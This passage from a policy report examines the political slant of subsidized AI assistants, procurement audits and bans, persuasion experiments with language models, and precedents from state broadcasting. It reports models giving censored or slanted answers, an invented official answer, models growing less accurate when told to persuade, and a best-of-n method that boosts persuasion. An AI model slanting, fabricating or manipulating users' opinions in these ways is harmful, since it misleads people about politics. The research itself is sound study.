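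A home-built model protects a country from foreign content rules but not from its own government. The Korean state chooses the operators and supplies the chips, which gives it some leverage over what the assistant says about the president. Sunflower's generous answer about the salaries of Ugandan members of parliament suggests that a model can pick up a local slant without an obvious order. The requirement to use other companies' models should help a little, since no single Korean developer's model would produce all the answers.

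Switzerland's Apertus is a cheaper option for everyone else. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They also published the training data and code, so researchers can search the data for state media text, as Waight and colleagues did with CulturaX. Publishing the data makes a slant easier to trace, but it doesn't guarantee balanced answers.

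Few developing countries could afford to repeat the Swiss training, but they don't need to, since anyone can download Apertus and adapt it. Its main disadvantage is likely to be that it is less capable than the leading models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as the larger Apertus model, and a small research programme will struggle to match the leading companies with each new release. Apertus may be good enough for translation or for questions about farming, and users who need more could combine it with another model.

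### Several suppliers, and tests before purchase

Using several suppliers is the easiest protection against a price rise or a suspension. A ministry can write its software to work with a Chinese, an American and a European model, and switch when one becomes expensive or unavailable. It has to test each model separately, and anyone who retrains the models has to repeat part of the retraining for each one.

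Using two suppliers protects less well against slant. American models also favour Beijing more when they answer in Chinese, and Chinese models share many American moral views, so models from two suppliers can easily give the same slanted answer. Comparing their answers is still useful, because the ministry can see from the disagreements which subjects a person should check.

A ministry can also test a model before paying for it. In the United States, CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI during federal purchasing, according to NIST. Most governments have no comparable testing centre, but the computing for a political audit is cheap. Translating the 216 requests that Liu and colleagues wrote into two more languages and asking each version ten times would produce 6,480 answers. At 500 tokens per answer and Kimi's price of about $3.40 per million tokens, they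 would cost about $11.

Finding people who know Kenyan politics and can judge answers in Swahili is the expensive part. AI judges could handle the clear refusals, so that these people only need to review the subtler answers. The ministry should test the finished product, including the host's filters and any local retraining, because an audit of the base model may no longer apply. It should repeat the test after every update and require the supplier to announce updates in advance.

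Researchers have shown that tests can find refusals and slant, but not yet that purchasing audits lead suppliers to fix them. A large buyer is more likely to get fixes than a small one. Alibaba might change Qwen for Indonesia but ignore a request from a single Ugandan district. The district would then have to retrain the model or choose another.

### Bans and their cost to poorer users

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They consider the models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). They also want the United States to build up its own open models. Their proposal would leave most private companies free to use Qwen, and it wouldn't apply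 to a Ugandan non-profit unless the non-profit worked on a US federal contract.

A ban is simple, since a defence ministry doesn't have to find every hidden flaw in a model it refuses to use. But a ban by country of origin needs a rule for whether it covers derivatives, such as a Singaporean model built on Qwen and perhaps an American one trained on DeepSeek's answers. Just Security argues that a rushed ban would fail because nobody can recall weights already downloaded, and recommends tests, standards and narrower restrictions instead.

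In poorer countries, a broad ban could take away the only assistant that works. When Akera and colleagues asked how to apply for a passport in Acholi, a language of northern Uganda, Sunflower listed the steps, while ChatGPT took it for a question about distance. They chose the example to show Sunflower at its best, but a person who speaks only Acholi would gain nothing from a politically neutral assistant that couldn't understand the question. Requiring a home-built model could have the same effect, because Uganda would have to pay for the expensive early training that Sunbird got from Alibaba for free.

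Supporters of restrictions can reply that there are now alternatives to Qwen. Gemma, Inkling and Apertus can also be downloaded, and Sunbird has already used Gemma for newer work. Sunbird can train any of them on much of its collection of Ugandan text and recordings, which is its most valuable contribution. Switching to a new base model would still take money and time, and a small team might have to drop some of its languages in the process.

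The reply is strongest for offices that handle secrets or write school history lessons, where a hidden slant or flaw could do the most harm and a government can afford a replacement. It is much weaker for an assistant that helps farmers with crop diseases. In that case, a government could keep using the Chinese model, test it in the farmers' own languages, and pay for a second version built on a different base model before banning the first.

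## Whether an assistant's slant changes what users believe

To test whether an assistant changes what people believe, researchers randomly assign them to different assistants and compare their opinions afterwards. Audits can't show this because they measure only the model's answers. In the largest experiments, researchers instruct the assistant to argue for a position. A subsidized assistant is more likely to influence a student in Nairobi by slanting its answer to a question the student asked for other reasons, or by leaving something out, than by arguing. Researchers have studied slanted answers a fair amount, but refusals and omissions very little.

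### Models that try to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told the model which side to take. Compared with a control group, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, and those who initially disagreed with that side moved an average of 15.2 points.

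Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the user added less than half a point. But the most persuasive models were also less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

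Small models can be persuasive too. Hackenburg and colleagues built a system that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies, which raised the effect of a small open-weight Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as GPT-4o's. A government or party that hosts an open-weight model could use the same method, whichever country the model came from.

Lin and colleagues found that short chats with AI also moved potential voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less. The effect appeared among both Trump and Harris supporters before the 2024 American election (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not apply to real campaigns because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that humans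 have no advantage over AI in this kind of debate. Its comparison groups included elite debaters, four of them world champions.

Much of the effect wears off. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats who spent five minutes talking to a bot about Republican views on the environment felt almost 10 points warmer towards Republicans than those who had talked about cats and dogs. About a third of that effect remained a week later. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found no lasting effects from a similar conversation and suggests that repeated exposure may be necessary.

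### Slant that users did not ask for

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave each of 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without mentioning that it might be biased. Participants used it to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About 80 percent of their first messages asked what the subject was.

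On subjects that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative version of the assistant moved further in a conservative direction than Democrats who used the neutral one. Their odds of a larger conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high (regression coefficient 0.98). Republicans who used the liberal version moved in a liberal direction. On subjects that liberals usually support, the liberal version had no extra effect, because the neutral version had already moved both groups in a liberal direction.

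In a second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing a budget, and the assistant commented on their plan. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version gave education 5.0 points more and public safety 6.6 points less. Participants who noticed the bias still seemed to be influenced by it.

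Fisher and colleagues gave the model a strong slant by telling it what position to take on each subject. There is less evidence on the milder slants that models have by default. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues in which 935 registered American voters, including Trump and Biden supporters, had five exchanges with ordinary models. Across the whole group, the Democratic nominee's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

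Assistants that suggest text can influence the writer. Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University and his colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

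Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. People's opinions moved even when they rejected the suggested text, and warnings about bias made little difference. A student who uses an assistant to draft an essay on Chinese lending to Kenya could therefore pick up the assistant's slant without asking for its opinion.

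Warnings can work better in a conversation than with suggested text. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison had ChatGPT try to correct 2,144 Americans' mistaken beliefs about economics. Telling some participants beforehand that its training data favoured the opposing party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 percent. Perhaps people argue back when they expect a hostile opponent, but read a suggested half-sentence less critically.

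### Chinese labels and Chinese models

A warning that an assistant is Chinese may not have the same effect. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), 403 Americans debated a chatbot introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Both were GPT-4o, which argued against whatever the participant believed. Average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale, and the label made no detectable difference. The study could rule out a difference of more than about 0.28 standard deviations, but not a smaller one.

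Before they talked to the Chinese chatbot, participants trusted its intentions less, though they considered it just as competent. They still accepted its arguments, so an assistant might spread a country's views without making the country more popular.

The study had no control group that skipped the debate, and people who start with extreme answers often give milder ones the second time. Some of the 10-point rise may therefore not be due to the chatbot. This shouldn't affect the comparison between the two labels, because it would apply equally to both. The choice of topics is a more serious limitation. The debates were about government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid, and Americans might be more suspicious of a Chinese chatbot that argued about Taiwan.

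*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested a real Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.1, alongside five American ones. The study had 4,088 Americans talk to one of the six about policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, climate and AI, while a control group talked about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Opinions on the American political questions moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10, though some of that is ordinary variation in people's answers between two surveys.

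Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the models' effects. This fits Haslett and colleagues' finding that Chinese and American models give similar answers to moral questions. But China's content rules have little to do with American tax policy, so the experiment couldn't show how DeepSeek affects opinions on subjects that Beijing cares about.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used Chinese models. Nine of the 13 in their first study were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which the researchers instructed to argue about British issues. There seems to be no published experiment in which people ask a real Chinese assistant about China, or about their own country's dealings with China, and then report what they believe.

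Open weights would make this experiment fairly easy. Researchers could randomly assign Kenyan students to use either the original DeepSeek-R1 or R1 1776, which Perplexity retrained to remove the censorship. Both groups would research the same subjects, such as Hong Kong or the Chinese-financed railway from Mombasa. The two models are otherwise similar, so any difference in what the students believed would probably come from the retraining. The researchers would also have to check both models' answers for mistakes.

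### Refusals and missing information

Someone who gets a refusal might become suspicious and look elsewhere, or might drop the subject. The closest experiment is by Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people a series of 18 questions and responses, some correct, some false and, for most groups, some refusals. People were most satisfied with the correct answers, but they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

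Refusals also didn't make the AI seem more careful, since people rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction only when refusals were rare.

Nahar and colleagues left out political questions, and the refusals they tested either gave no reason or cited a lack of good information. People may react differently when they suspect censorship. If the results carry over to political questions, a developer can keep users happier by replacing refusals with official wording, as the newer Qwen models seem to do. Users might even prefer the invented answer that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist to an honest refusal.

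The best evidence on missing political information predates chatbots. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment that gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. The experiment involved 1,800 students, according to Quartz's *Access to the uncensored media changes Chinese views*. Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news. Students who received temporary incentives to read it did so, and they kept reading after the incentives ended.

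Reading the uncensored internet changed the views of students in China. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that newly exposed students were 42.4 percent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64 percent more likely to consider studying abroad. They were also more pessimistic about China's economy and government. They passed on only a little of what they learned to other students.

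Free access to an assistant may have little political effect if people don't ask it political questions. An Indian student who uses an assistant only for chemistry homework won't learn about Hong Kong from a free year of ChatGPT, and won't be affected by DeepSeek's refusals either. A teacher who sets an essay on Hong Kong could change this in a week. Whoever prompts people to ask may therefore have more political influence than whoever pays for the assistant. Yang made a similar point about uncensored news to the American Economic Association: "We need to tell people where to look."

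The students in Beijing differ from most users of subsidized assistants in two important ways. The students had to choose to open a foreign news site, whereas an assistant can bring up politics without being asked, as Qwen did in its answer about Taiwanese food. Chinese censorship also covered most of the students' other sources, while a Kenyan who gets a refusal from DeepSeek can search the web or ask ChatGPT. In Kenya, a refusal probably keeps people from learning something only if they don't look further.

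### An illustrative calculation

An assistant's overall influence depends on how often people ask it about subjects on which it is slanted. Good public data on this don't exist for countries such as Kenya or Indonesia, so all the numbers in this example are assumptions.

Suppose a million people in one country each have 30 conversations a month with a Chinese assistant. If 2 percent of those 30 million conversations are about politics, and 5 percent of the 600,000 political ones touch on subjects where the assistant is slanted, users have 30,000 slanted conversations a month. Suppose each one moves the user's opinion 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a third of the average effect when Hackenburg and colleagues told models to persuade. The average shift across all million users is then 0.09 points.

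The table shows how this average changes when one assumption moves and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Average shift per user per month, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 1 million | 100,000 to 10 million | 0.09 throughout |
| Conversations per user per month | 30 | 10 to 100 | 0.03 to 0.30 |
| Share of conversations about politics | 2 percent | 0.5 to 10 percent | 0.02 to 0.45 |
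| Share of political conversations on slanted subjects | 5 percent | 1 to 40 percent | 0.02 to 0.72 |
| Effect of one slanted conversation | 3 points | 1 to 10 points | 0.03 to 0.30 |

With more users, more people encounter the slant, but the average stays the same. Ten million users would have 300,000 slanted conversations a month.

The share of political conversations on slanted subjects is the least well-known input and affects the result most. Estimating it would require knowing what people ask and how the model answers in their language. If an assistant is slanted only on subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen, the share in Kenya could be 1 percent or less. It could be far higher if the slant extends to questions about Kenya's own opposition or human rights, as CEIAS's results for Kimi suggest it can.

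The average shift ranges from 0.0005 points a month, with every input at the bottom of its range, to 40 points a month, with every input at the top. Nobody's opinion could keep moving as fast as the upper figure implies. The calculation can't predict the influence of a real assistant, but it suggests that the influence on a typical user is small unless the slant reaches everyday political questions.

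Some users also encounter the slant much more often than average. In the starting example, at most 30,000 users, or 3 percent, have a slanted conversation in a given month. But in a history class on modern China, almost every question could touch on a slanted subject. This supports Lu and Winter-Levy's concern about schools, even if most people who use the same assistant never notice a slant.

### What short experiments leave out

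Most of these experiments lasted a few minutes, while people may use an assistant for years. Repeated exposure could make the effect larger, but fading limits how much. If 40 percent of each month's shift survives to the next month, as with GPT-4o, and what survives keeps fading at the same rate, then a monthly shift of 0.09 points levels off at about 0.15 points. If what survives the first month is permanent, the total would keep growing. Hackenburg and colleagues checked only once, so their study can't show which case is closer to the truth.

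People could also come to trust an assistant more as it proves useful. Someone whose assistant has given good advice on crops or homework for a year may be readier to believe what it says about politics. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a record of success makes people more tolerant of later mistakes. In the experiment by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, people who considered the chatbot objective tended to change their minds more. But they rated its objectivity after the debate, so being convinced may have made them rate it higher.

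Experiments make people pay attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many would hold long, detailed political discussions with an AI outside a paid survey. Users also hear from friends, newspapers and politicians. These sources may contradict the assistant or repeat its slant, but an experiment that measures opinions straight after a chat gives them no time to influence the user.

Records of real conversations could show what people ask over months and whether their questions change. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that such records are more realistic than experiments but are not designed to show cause and effect. Companies also keep most of these records private. A supplier could publish what share of questions in each country are political without releasing anyone's conversations. With users' consent, it could also randomly vary how it answers some political questions and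 survey those users later.

Except in Chen and Yang's Beijing study, nearly all the participants in these experiments lived in rich countries, mostly the United States and the UK. People in Uganda or Indonesia may react differently. Americans already have strong opinions about their own parties, whereas a Ugandan may have no firm view on Taiwan and so be easier to influence. Someone who reads only Luganda also has fewer places to check an answer. But a Ugandan may care so little about Taiwan that a changed opinion affects nothing else. To learn whether an assistant's slant matters in Uganda, researchers would have to test it there, on subjects that could affect how Ugandans vote or what their government does.

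## What subsidized foreign broadcasting achieved

Governments have paid to reach foreign audiences for almost a century, first by radio and later by television. Researchers can therefore study how years of access to another country's media affected people's opinions, which they can't yet do for subsidized assistants. The best studies found real effects, though some worked against the broadcasting country.

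### Budgets and audiences

The BBC World Service began in 1932 as the Empire Service. Its budget for 2025-26 was £358 million, according to the National Audit Office (2025), which checks British public spending. The Foreign Office paid £137 million of this, and the rest came from the licence fee that British households pay. The service reached 313 million people a week in 2024-25, at a cost of a little over £1 per person a year. One of its purposes is to reflect British culture and values to the world, but the BBC makes its own editorial decisions.

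The service's funding fell by 21 percent in real terms between 2021-22 and 2025-26. It closed some television and radio services to save money, and its weekly audience fell by 47 million in a year. AIB's *BBC achieves record-breaking global audience of more than half a billion* (2026) reports that the audience has since recovered to 355 million, and credits digital services and a run of major news stories. But competitors have filled some of the gaps. A member of the House of Lords said, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, that Russian-backed media now transmit on BBC Arabic's former radio frequency.

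The United States launched Voice of America in 1942 and Radio Free Europe in 1950. Voice of America broadcasts as an American outlet, while Radio Free Europe was meant to stand in for the free local media that communist countries lacked. The CIA secretly funded Radio Free Europe until the early 1970s. By 2024 the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which oversees both, had a budget of nearly $900 million and claimed 427 million weekly users across all its networks.

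Much of this ended after President Trump signed an executive order on 14 March 2025, from which Save VOA's *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* dates the closure. Voice of America stopped most of its broadcasts within days and later resumed broadcasting in only a few languages. In November 2026 a federal appeals court found that the administration had illegally fired the director, Michael Abramowitz, during what *Lake not allowed to fire VOA director and 'ignore' congressional statute* (Hoyt, 2026) calls a massive teardown of the agency. Abramowitz said he was eager to get back to work (Owen, 2026, *Voice of America director was fired illegally by former head Kari Lake*), but his return alone won't restore the staff or the audience.

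Radio Free Europe sued to keep its grant and survived with cuts. Radio Free Asia, which published the 2025 test of chatbots on Tiananmen, lost most of its funding. Semafor's *Who lost (the information war with) China?* describes Radio Free Asia's Tibetan and Uyghur services as a vital link to those communities, and reports that China's state-run Global Times celebrated the end of the "lie factory".

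Russia launched its English-language channel RT in 2005 and has spent several hundred million dollars a year on it. RT tends to imitate a partisan outlet in the country it addresses. The European Union banned it in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so a receiving government can shut out a broadcaster as well.

China earmarked $6.6 billion for overseas state media in 2009, according to *Foreign influencer operations* (Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly, 2026), though this may have covered several years. Its main international channel was renamed CGTN at the end of 2016. According to China Digital Times, the channel then became more assertive and directly disputed Western reports about the repression of Uyghurs, which it had previously ignored. Lingua Sinica (2026), which studies Chinese media, thinks Western researchers still pay too much attention to central outlets like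 CGTN and have an outdated picture of China's foreign messaging.

### A subsidy for private books and films

All of these governments paid for their own broadcasters. The closest precedent for subsidizing a private company's assistant is the Informational Media Guaranty programme, which Congress created in the Marshall Plan legislation of 1948. It helped American companies sell books, magazines and films in countries that were short of dollars.

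A bookseller in such a country could pay an American publisher in local currency, but the publisher couldn't exchange the money for dollars and so had little reason to sell. Under the programme, the US government took the local currency and paid the publisher in dollars at an agreed rate. Suppose a publisher sold 1,000 books for local currency worth $2,000. The government paid the publisher $2,000 and tried to spend the local currency on its own expenses in that country. If the currency had lost a quarter of its value by the time the government spent it, the subsidy came to $500.

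American officials decided which works were eligible and could exclude those they considered harmful to the country's interests. This gave the government some control over content, although it didn't write or publish the books and foreign customers chose which ones to buy. The American SI Exports Program works in a similar way, but its rules concern who owns a model and where it comes from, and the company decides how the model answers political questions.

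The older programme also had a clearer purpose. Just Security complains that the SI Exports Program may take credit for deals that companies would have closed anyway. The older programme removed an obvious obstacle, since in 1948 a publisher that couldn't convert its earnings would probably not have made the sale. Nigerian and Ethiopian developers can face a similar problem today when American companies charge for their models in dollars. If Washington let these developers pay in local currency, it would probably reach customers who can't buy now.

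The programme ended in the late 1960s. No study seems to have isolated its effect on readers' opinions, so the programme shows how such a subsidy can work but not whether it persuades anyone.

### Signals that crossed borders by accident

People choose what they watch and listen to, which makes the effects of broadcasting hard to measure. If listeners to Radio Free Europe disliked communism, they may have disliked it before they tuned in. Some researchers have got around this by comparing similar towns near each other, where hills or distance kept a foreign signal from reaching one of them.

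Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, used this method in East Germany, where most people could watch West German television but people in much of the Dresden district could not. They analyzed a once-secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, conducted between November 1988 and February 1989. About 30 percent of respondents in Dresden watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 97 percent in the other districts.

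Their calculation divides the difference in opinion between Dresden and the other districts by the difference in viewing. If support for the regime were 0.10 points higher in the other districts, for example, and viewing were 67 percentage points higher, the effect of watching would be 0.10 divided by 0.67, or about 0.15 points. This works only if nothing else that affected opinion differed between Dresden and the other districts. Kern and Hainmueller compared the districts' housing, consumer spending and votes in the 1946 elections, among other things, and found no sign that Dresden was fundamentally different.

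West German television made young East Germans more supportive of the communist regime. After adjustment for people's backgrounds, support rose by about 0.19 to 0.26 points on three questions with a four-point scale, an increase the researchers equate to 11 to 15 percent. People also applied to leave the country less often where West German television was available. Within the Dresden district, counties without it had 6.0 applications a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception.

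The likely reason is that people watched for fun. Access to West German television raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, a larger effect than any on political opinion. When the East German town of Weissenberg illegally put up a satellite dish, local party officials and the mayor pleaded to keep it, reporting that residents were more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. In August 1988 the party leadership legalised almost all private dishes.

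The survey left out older people. Kern and Hainmueller measured the combined effect of West German news and entertainment, and they don't claim that the news did nothing to weaken the regime. According to The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), Kern later used the same differences in reception to study the protests of 1989 and argued that West German television had not helped cause them.

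Serbian radio made Croatian listeners more hostile to Serbia. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, studied Croatian villages near the Serbian border, where the two countries had fought a war from 1991 to 1995. Serbian public radio was intended for Serbs in Serbia, but its signal reached some of these villages, and Croats understand the language. The researchers took an ordinary radio to 139 villages and picked up a Serbian public station in 16 of them.

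In the 2007 parliamentary election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties averaged about 7 percent of the vote, and their share was 2.3 percentage points higher in villages that received Serbian radio. Graffiti insulting Serbs was also about twice as common there. The researchers estimate that the radio changed the votes of 3 to 4 percent of the people who heard it. As a check, they looked at villages that received Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, and found they were no more nationalistic.

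The researchers also ran a laboratory experiment in which 80 ethnic Croatian students heard different mixes of radio broadcasts. Those who heard some Serbian radio became more hostile to Serbs than those who heard only Croatian stations. The increase was larger for Serbian public radio than for a private Serbian station with a more neutral attitude to Croats, so the content seems to have mattered, not just the reminder that Serbia was nearby. Media experts in Croatia told the researchers that people tuned in partly for singers from the Yugoslav era and heard the political content as well.

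Russian television in Ukraine helped the side it favoured, at least where that side already had support. *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (Peisakhin and Rozenas, 2018) compared places near the Russian border that received Russian television with neighbouring places that did not. It studied Ukraine's two elections of 2014, held soon after Russia annexed Crimea.

Russian television was more likely to sway people in places that had previously supported pro-Russian candidates. People who already disliked Russia either didn't change their views or turned further against it. Because the region had a history of voting for pro-Russian candidates, the broadcasts helped politicians opposed to Ukraine's new government overall. Surveys showed that viewers' attitudes had changed too, so the broadcasts did more than get sympathisers to vote.

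### Videos from Beijing and Washington

Unlike these three studies, *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience* (Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested media that governments had designed to make foreigners like their political systems. Its 6,276 participants, in 19 countries including Kenya, Nigeria, India and Indonesia, watched real videos from Chinese and American government media.

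The researchers randomly assigned people to watch two Chinese videos, two American videos, one of each, or two nature videos. The Chinese videos were accurate but slanted, and were clearly labeled. A member of the team gives the results for three of the groups in *China's Authoritarian Pitch Gains Ground Globally* (The Diplomat, 2024).

| Videos | Preferred China's political model to America's | Preferred China's economic model to America's |
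|---|---|---|
| Two nature videos | 16 percent | 30 percent |
| Two Chinese videos | 54 percent | 58 percent |
| One Chinese and one American | 32 percent | 40 percent |

American videos had a smaller effect, raising preference for the American political model by 8 percentage points (Mazzocco 2023, *Chinese State Media Abroad*). One reason may be that most people already preferred that model, which left fewer to win over.

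The jump from 16 to 54 percent makes the change sound larger than it was. The average participant moved from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one, and a small move across the middle of a scale can change which model many people say they prefer. Many participants also knew little about China. In the group that watched nature videos, 43 percent thought China was a democracy and 48 percent thought its citizens had a right to free speech. Opinions based on so little knowledge are probably easy to change, and might change back just as easily. The researchers questioned participants straight after the videos, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted.

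The Chinese videos worked best in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. They mostly showed China reducing poverty, building infrastructure and responding to its citizens' needs, while the American ones praised freedoms and diversity more abstractly. A Kenyan viewer may have found the Chinese subjects more relevant.

In a newer experiment, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly built a copy of TikTok and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Some feeds included videos from Chinese state media, others included videos from pro-China influencers, and the rest had neither. The influencer videos made people more favourable to China, while the state media videos made them less favourable and angrier.

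The most effective influencer videos showed modern Chinese cities, electric cars and infrastructure. The state media videos that did the most damage criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power. The influencers may also have seemed more independent, but Incerti and colleagues can't separate the effect of the presenter from that of the subject. Although opinions changed, neither kind of video affected how many people tried to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over Tiananmen.

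### Satellite television for African villages

China has also paid for the equipment people need to watch television. At a summit in Johannesburg in December 2015, Xi Jinping promised satellite television to 10,000 African villages. The Chinese government paid for the project, and StarTimes, a private pay-television company from Beijing, carried it out. StarTimes already sold cheap digital television in much of Africa, and the project introduced it to new customers.

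A village typically received a few solar-powered projectors and televisions for public places such as schools and clinics, and dishes and decoders for about 20 households. If all 10,000 villages got this, the project connected about 200,000 households directly. At five people per household, that is about a million people, less than 0.1 percent of Africa's population. Neighbours and schoolchildren would have watched too, and StarTimes reached many more people through its ordinary subscriptions.

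Football was one of StarTimes's main attractions, and the service also offered African channels, films, and Chinese dramas dubbed into languages such as Swahili and Hausa. CGTN was included, but a family that subscribed for football had no particular reason to watch it. StarTimes could affect what people saw mainly by choosing which channels to offer. If the cheapest package includes CGTN but the BBC costs extra, poorer viewers get Beijing's account of the news without the BBC's. The American democracy group Freedom House reported in 2020 that some Chinese-owned digital television providers had manipulated content to favour Beijing, though its finding covered several regions, not just Africa.

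The evidence on African opinion is weaker than the evidence from Croatia or Ukraine. Catie Snow Bailard's 2016 article *China in Africa* used surveys from six African countries and found signs that a larger Chinese media presence went with more favourable views of China. With only six countries, it is hard to separate the effect of the media from the effect of everything else China was doing there. Mazzocco describes research by Yu Xie and Yongai Jin in which countries with more Chinese investment also had better opinions of China. Investment, such as a new road, could therefore explain a change in opinion that appears to come from television.

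A 2018 study by Herman Wasserman and Dani Madrid-Morales, based on focus groups with university students in Kenya and South Africa, found that few of the students followed Chinese news media and many were sceptical of them. But students in cities have plenty of alternatives, and people in a village with its first satellite dish might respond differently.

The village project could have provided a much better test if China and the host governments had chosen the villages by lottery from a longer list. Researchers could then have surveyed the winners and losers a few years later. They could still compare villages that got their equipment early with similar ones that got it late, provided that officials didn't choose the friendliest villages first.

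### Who watches and who changes their mind

Entertainment attracted people who would not have looked for foreign political content. This gave the political content a larger audience, but the entertainment could have a political effect of its own, as it did in East Germany.

Experiments that make people watch something don't measure whether they would choose to watch it. Incerti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Egami and others, which found that the people CGTN persuades most are the least likely to choose to watch it. Suppose that two Chinese videos raise preference for China's political model by 38 percentage points, and that 5 percent of a country's people watch such videos by choice. The national figure would then rise by at most 1.9 points, and by less if some viewers were already convinced or the effect faded. The Croatian estimate of 3 to 4 percent of listeners is probably a better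 guide to the effect of broadcasting in ordinary life, though it concerns votes, which are harder to change than survey answers.

The audience's existing views can also determine whether a broadcast helps or hurts its sender. In an invented example, a broadcast moves sympathetic viewers 5 points towards the sender and hostile viewers 3 points away. In a region where 70 percent are sympathetic and the rest hostile, the average moves 2.6 points towards the sender. If only 30 percent are sympathetic, it moves 0.6 points away. Peisakhin and Rozenas found this kind of split, so we can infer little from a success in eastern Ukraine about what the same programmes would do in Poland.

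Serbian public radio is a warning for Beijing in particular. Its nationalist programs were made for Serbs but offended the Croats who overheard them. China likewise wrote its chatbot rules for a domestic audience, but they can also affect the answers foreigners get. A Kenyan who asks about food in Taiwan and gets a statement about Chinese sovereignty may find it strange or annoying. The reaction would probably be much milder than in Croatia, though, because Kenya has had no war with China.

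### How an assistant differs from a broadcaster

A government that can afford an international television channel could afford a basic assistant for a similar number of people. If someone has 30 conversations a month, with one 1,000-token answer in each, a year's answers come to 360,000 tokens. At Kimi's price of about $3.40 per million tokens, they would cost about $1.22, roughly what the World Service spends on each weekly user. This estimate excludes the cost of training the model and processing the user's questions.

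Viewers can usually tell who is behind a broadcast. CGTN shows its logo, so people who distrust the Chinese government can change the channel. An assistant such as Sunflower may give its users no sign of who is behind it. Hiding the source probably helps a sender most where people dislike that sender, as the backlash against state media on TikTok suggests. It may matter less elsewhere. The Chinese videos in the 19-country experiment persuaded people despite their labels, and telling Americans that a chatbot was Chinese made no detectable difference to how much it persuaded them.

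Broadcasters send everyone the same programme, while an assistant writes a separate answer for each person. It could praise China's railways to an engineer and avoid the criticism of America that made TikTok users angry. In experiments, tailoring AI-written arguments to the user has added very little to their persuasiveness on average, so tailoring might mainly help a government avoid backlash. An assistant is also at a disadvantage because it mostly responds to questions. CGTN's editors can air a film about Xinjiang tonight. Alibaba can shape what Qwen says about Xinjiang, but a user in Kampala has to raise that or a related subject first.

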